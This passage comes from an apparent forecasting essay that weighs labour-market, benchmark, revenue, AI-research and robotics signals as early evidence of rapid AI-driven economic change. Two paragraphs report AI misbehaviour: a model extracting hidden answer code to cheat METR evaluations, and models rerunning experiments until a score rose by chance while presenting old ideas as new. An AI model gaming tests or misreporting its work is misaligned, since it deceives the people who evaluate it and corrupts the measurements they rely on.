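| Unemployment among people from exposed jobs | Rises slightly | Rises far above that of other workers without a recession | Several months |
| Participation, ages 25 to 54 | Roughly steady | Falls by several points | Several years |
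| Output and total hours worked | Output grows within its usual range and hours change little | Output accelerates while hours fall | One to two years |

Employment of experienced workers is probably the best of these measures. A forecaster might see a 30 percent chance that by the end of 2028 employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in exposed jobs will fall 10 percent behind that of their peers if a rapid transformation is coming, and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing such a fall would multiply the odds of a rapid transformation by six, raising its probability from, say, 30 percent to 72 percent. Not seeing it would lower the probability from 30 percent to only 24 percent.

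A fall in employment among people in their late twenties could be a delayed effect of the hiring slowdown that has already happened. Firms that hired fewer 23-year-olds in 2024 will have fewer 28-year-olds in 2029, even if AI never learns to do the older workers' jobs. A fall among people over 35, or a rise in dismissals, would be new evidence. The earliest sign may come from occupations that employ few graduates, because the gap in the ADP data for those occupations already extends to workers aged up to 30.

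A fall in pay would help show that employers no longer need the workers, but it may come late. Employers seldom cut wages, so pay usually falls by lagging inflation over several years, and official US figures for individual occupations appear only once a year. Pay falling in only a few exposed jobs, as it did in many clerical jobs when offices bought computers, would also fit the gradual-change view. The evidence would favour a rapid transformation if pay for experienced lawyers, programmers and managers all fell relative to pay for electricians within two or three years.

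Unemployment in exposed jobs is quicker to measure. A survey of 3,000 people from such jobs would put a 3 percent unemployment rate within about 0.6 points of the truth, so it could detect a rise of a point or two within months. But surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one aren't counted in any occupation. A rise may also have causes other than AI. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations had grown since 2019 mainly because people took longer to find work, not because more of them lost or left jobs, and weak hiring in general could explain that. Company announcements are little help in identifying the cause, since DG Trésor warns that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

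Labour force participation is the slowest measure for telling the views apart. Economists' forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues imply that even rapid AI progress would lower it by only about 0.15 percentage points a year. Looking only at people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of ageing, but such a small change would still take many years to detect. A much faster fall would count against those forecasts, though people might also stop working because AI had made them richer.

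Output helps to distinguish automation from weak demand. When an industry loses workers because customers are buying less, its output falls too, but when machines take over the work, output holds up or grows. A few industries with rising output and falling employment would fit either view, since American farms have produced more with fewer people for most of the past century. In a central bank survey described by Genre and Parpais, some 7,000 French firms forecast a similar pattern, with higher productivity and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

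The same pattern across a whole economy would be much harder to reconcile with gradual change. One year of data would not be enough, because productivity often jumps around recessions. But if US output grew by 5 percent a year and hours worked fell by 2 percent a year for two years without a recession, output per hour would be rising by about 7 percent a year, well above its usual range. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hours worked were still rising slightly.

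## Which signals should move before GDP does?

By the time output per hour is growing by 7 percent a year across a whole economy, a transformation is already under way, so earlier warnings have to come from the steps that lead to it. AI must be able to do the work, firms must hand the work over, and customers must pay for the results. In most models of explosive growth, AI must also speed up research and take over physical production. The best-known figures measure what AI can do and are now among the weakest evidence for distinguishing rapid transformation from gradual change.

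### What AI can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold rise each year. The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with easily checked answers. At that growth rate, time horizons would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, in November 2027, and more than a working year in November 2028.

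The growth could also speed up. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this, because a model that can plan and correct its errors well enough to complete a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

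These results are strong evidence against forecasts that assume AI will stay roughly as it was in 2023, as Acemoglu's does. They are much weaker evidence for choosing between the two main views, because Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to improve and base their forecast of gradual change largely on slow adoption. Suppose a score above 40 percent by the end of 2026 had a 60 percent chance if a rapid transformation was coming and a 40 percent chance if it wasn't. Such a score would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise a 30 percent probability of a rapid transformation to 39 percent.

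Time horizons can also depend heavily on scoring. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. That difference equals about 16 months of progress at the present rate. METR considered neither figure reliable.

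Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes models easier to train.

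Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that time horizons reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks involve no cooperation and few penalties for mistakes. Those are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours. But the Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for, and its scores have also risen very quickly, so the progress is not just a product of METR's method.

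### Reliability on real work

The first two rows of this table come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often AI agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. The other two come from fitting a METR-style curve to those estimates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
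| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 25 percent success | 2.7 hours | 12 hours |
| Task length at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but their reliability on short tasks hardly improved. The figures for 80 percent success are rough, since they lie far outside the data. However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a similar figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google.

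Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete are 33 times too high for OpenAI's real tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. If real and benchmark time horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would delay AI's effects by only about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean a longer delay. On OpenAI's figures, he seems to be right about tasks that agents complete reliably, but the length of task they complete a quarter of the time has grown about as fast as METR's time horizons.

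Reliability determines how much a firm gains from AI. Suppose a person can do a task in an hour, or spend 15 minutes checking an AI system's attempt and redo the task if the attempt failed. If the AI succeeds a fraction *p* of the time, the average task takes the person

0.25 + (1 − p) hours

At OpenAI's 46 percent success rate, a task takes the person an average of 0.79 hours instead of one hour, so they get 27 percent more done. At 80 percent they get 2.2 times as much done. With perfect AI they get only four times as much done, because they still check everything. If the firm trusts the AI enough to stop checking, its output no longer depends on how many people it employs.

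People who expect gradual change think supervising AI will be a large part of human work for decades, while in most fast scenarios AI soon needs little supervision. The spread of unsupervised AI work is therefore better evidence of fast change than another rise in benchmark scores.

### How firms use AI

Surveys that count the firms using AI can miss this change. If half of all firms use AI for 2 percent of their work and save a third of the time, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.3 percent. If only a tenth of firms use AI, but for 60 percent of their work, the same saving raises productivity by 2 percent.

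Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI use is growing rapidly, though from a low level. They also note that open models have recently gained a large share on services that let customers switch easily between models. These customers tend to use AI heavily, so their choices may be an early sign of what other firms will do.

The most detailed figures on intensive AI use come from OpenAI's researchers. In June 2026, their AI agents worked fewer hours than the researchers did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by September the agents were working 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, though they rarely did high-level planning. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were using at least $23,000 worth each.

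Agents' working hours are an unreliable measure of what they achieve, because an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds to the total. Researchers do seem to value the help, though. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Those answers were hypothetical, and AI researchers are probably easier to persuade to use AI than other workers.

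Similar figures from insurers, hospitals or accounting firms would be much stronger evidence. They could appear one to three years before GDP changes, because a firm can hand work over to AI long before enough others do to affect national output. A forecaster should check that the work is still done well, since a firm under pressure to cut costs might stop checking AI's work too soon.

### Faster AI research

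AI that speeds up AI research could shorten every later step. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It found that the company's index of its models' abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

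1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring before AI lets it make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) The estimate of 1.7 years of progress per year is just short of that point, but it is uncertain enough that Anthropic may already have passed it.

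Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, saying it could help competitors. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that the computing used to train models did not grow faster, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

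Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but its index of AI abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The index is better evidence than the interview, though it may not yet reflect the last few months.

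Google DeepMind's documentation for the model lists the company's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". FutureSearch (2026) gives a roughly 30 percent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

Staff opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Bottlenecks could explain much of the difference between 12 and 1.9. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers how much faster coding can help when other parts of research stay slow. If a researcher spends half the time coding, and AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, the total speed-up is

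1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8

Even instant coding could only double output until AI also sped up the other half.

How much AI speeds up research is hard to measure, even for people who follow it closely. When the *AI 2027* team compared its scenario with events in early 2026, AI's contribution to research was behind schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland explain in comments on a Second Thoughts article that this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Lifland calls the figure an educated guess.

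### Can AI invent new methods?

Experiments on whole research projects avoid some of these problems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train a language model. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip but no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

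Adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and it appeared to be copied from earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their reports presented old or useless ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra did better but still fell short of the human method, even though it had probably seen that method in its training data, which suggests that carrying out ideas was a problem as well as coming up with them.

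This was one project, so it is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed at others. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more projects that ended similarly. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Cost matters too, because a company will hand research to AI only if AI gives better value than people. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1 percent gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best of six AI models had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, above which people gave better value.

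An expenditure horizon of $1 million would be strong evidence that AI could replace research teams, even though GDP would not have moved. But the estimate for human work is very uncertain, and the AI models started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times. Newer models could do much better.

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI producing important new ideas. In *AI #196*, Zvi describes a rapid run of proofs in November, including one of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

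This is what the rapid-transformation view predicts for one field, since mathematical research now depends much more on computing and less on the number of mathematicians. Growth models require the same change in the fields that improve products, and many of those fields depend on slower physical tests. The count could also overstate the lasting effect if it reflects a backlog of old problems that can be solved only once. At the recent pace, the other 68 problems would run out in about a year. Comparable results in chemistry or engineering would be stronger evidence.

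### Revenue

Revenue shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $60 billion in spring 2026 and more than $100 billion by July. Anthropic alone reached about $30 billion around April and $65 billion in September.

Revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of GDP in an economy the size of the United States. The table shows this revenue tripling every year, with GDP held at its present size. The last two columns show how many percentage points this would add to annual growth if all or half of the revenue were new output.

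| Years from now | Revenue, share of GDP | Added growth, all new output | Added growth, half new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 8.1% | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

In the second year, AI companies' revenue would be about $900 billion, which would be obvious, while GDP growth might still be within its usual range. GDP would probably show the change by the third year, so revenue would give about a year's warning.

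The right-hand columns matter because revenue differs from value added, the part of a sale that a company contributes itself. GDP doesn't separately count AI that a business buys, because it is an input, like a bakery's flour. If a law firm shifts $100,000 of spending from outside researchers to AI, AI revenue rises by $100,000, but GDP doesn't change until the researchers find other work. Many customers also live abroad, so some of the benefit to firms that use AI will appear in other countries' GDP.

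Revenue can also understate AI's effect. If the price of a task falls by half and firms buy twice as much, revenue stays the same. A firm that switches to a free open model might get more work done while AI companies earn less from it.

Revenue can't keep tripling for long. After five years it would equal 73 percent of today's GDP, so either GDP would have grown enormously or the tripling would have stopped. It could stop much sooner if AI companies run short of computing or if competition lowers prices. In spring 2026 an HSBC analyst forecast that Anthropic's revenue would reach $241 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 39 percent a year from the September level. Recent growth has been much faster, but young companies often slow down abruptly once they have sold to the most willing customers.

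Investors' money could also create a false alarm. A start-up that raises $10 million and spends it on AI adds $10 million to AI revenue even if nobody buys its product. Customers who pay more each year out of their own profits would be more reliable evidence.

Revenue above $100 billion fits both views. In the comments on the Second Thoughts article, its author calls the revenue extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but lower than one would expect from models' benchmark scores. That would make sense if firms find AI valuable but still struggle to fit it into their work. Revenue of $900 billion in 2028 would be harder to explain on the gradual-change view, though a technology that spread quickly through office work and then levelled off could also produce it.

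### Physical production

Factories, farms and building sites can limit growth even if AI can do all office work. A fully automated economy that invests a fifth of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines to wear each year would grow only 7 percent a year if each robot cost $50,000 and did $30,000 worth of work a year. To grow 30 percent a year, it would need each robot to do $87,500 worth of work a year at the same price. The ratio of a robot's useful work to its price is therefore a good signal to watch, though it determines growth in this way only when machines do nearly everything.

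Sales of robots could give several years' warning. Suppose general-purpose robots replaced 100,000 American workers, and their number doubled every year. After four years they would do the work of 1.6 million people, about 1 percent of the labour force, and after seven years about 8 percent. If their number grew fivefold each year, they would do the work of more than 7 percent of the labour force after three years.

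In May 2026, AI Frontiers noted that robots still struggled with folding laundry and washing dishes. Progress on such tasks would be a useful sign, but a person may be steering the robot remotely in a demonstration. Official figures for output per hour are less likely to mislead. Productivity growth of 10 percent a year for two years in construction or warehousing, with output rising, would be very unusual if AI were changing the economy gradually. A forecaster should still check whether the least productive companies had closed, because that also raises average productivity.

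### Comparing the signals

The thresholds, dates and probabilities in this table are judgements, not published estimates. "Rapid" means US growth leaves its historical range by 2035, and "gradual" means it doesn't.

| Signal | Deadline (end of year) | Chance if rapid | Chance if gradual | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't | Likely lead over GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon above 200 hours | 2027 | 85% | 65% | 1.3 | 0.4 | Three years or more |
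| Remote Labor Index above 80 percent | 2027 | 75% | 55% | 1.4 | 0.6 | Two years or more |
| AI does a tenth of office work outside technology companies with nobody checking each result | 2028 | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.7 | One to three years |
| Outside evaluators find that AI has tripled the pace of AI progress at two leading companies | 2028 | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.7 | One to five years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue above $900 billion a year | 2028 | 45% | 15% | 3 | 0.6 | About one year |
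| Output per hour in construction or warehousing up 10 percent a year for two years | 2029 | 25% | 3% | 8 | 0.8 | One to three years |

A fall in employment among experienced office workers would be one of the strongest signals in the table, with a ratio of about six.

A stall in AI capability would be more informative than continued improvement. Time horizons will pass 200 hours by the end of 2027 even if they double only every four and a half months, so passing that mark is likely under both views. If time horizons fall short of it, a 30 percent probability of a rapid transformation would drop to about 15 percent, given the likelihood ratio of 0.4.

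The signals are not independent. AI that triples the pace of research will probably also sell well, so a forecaster who has already seen the research signal should learn less from revenue. Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent chance of a rapid transformation, or odds of 0.43. By the end of 2028 evaluators have confirmed the research speed-up, which multiplies the odds by 4, and revenue has passed $900 billion. Because the two are related, the forecaster uses a ratio of 1.5 for revenue instead of 3. A year later, productivity in construction and warehousing still looks ordinary, which multiplies the odds by 0.8:

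0.43 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.1

The probability is now 67 percent. Using the full ratio of 3 for revenue would have counted some of the same evidence twice and given 80 percent. Ordinary GDP growth through 2029 should lower the 67 percent further, but only a little, because the forecaster has already allowed for the lack of change in construction and warehousing. In most fast scenarios, GDP would not jump until physical production had begun to change.
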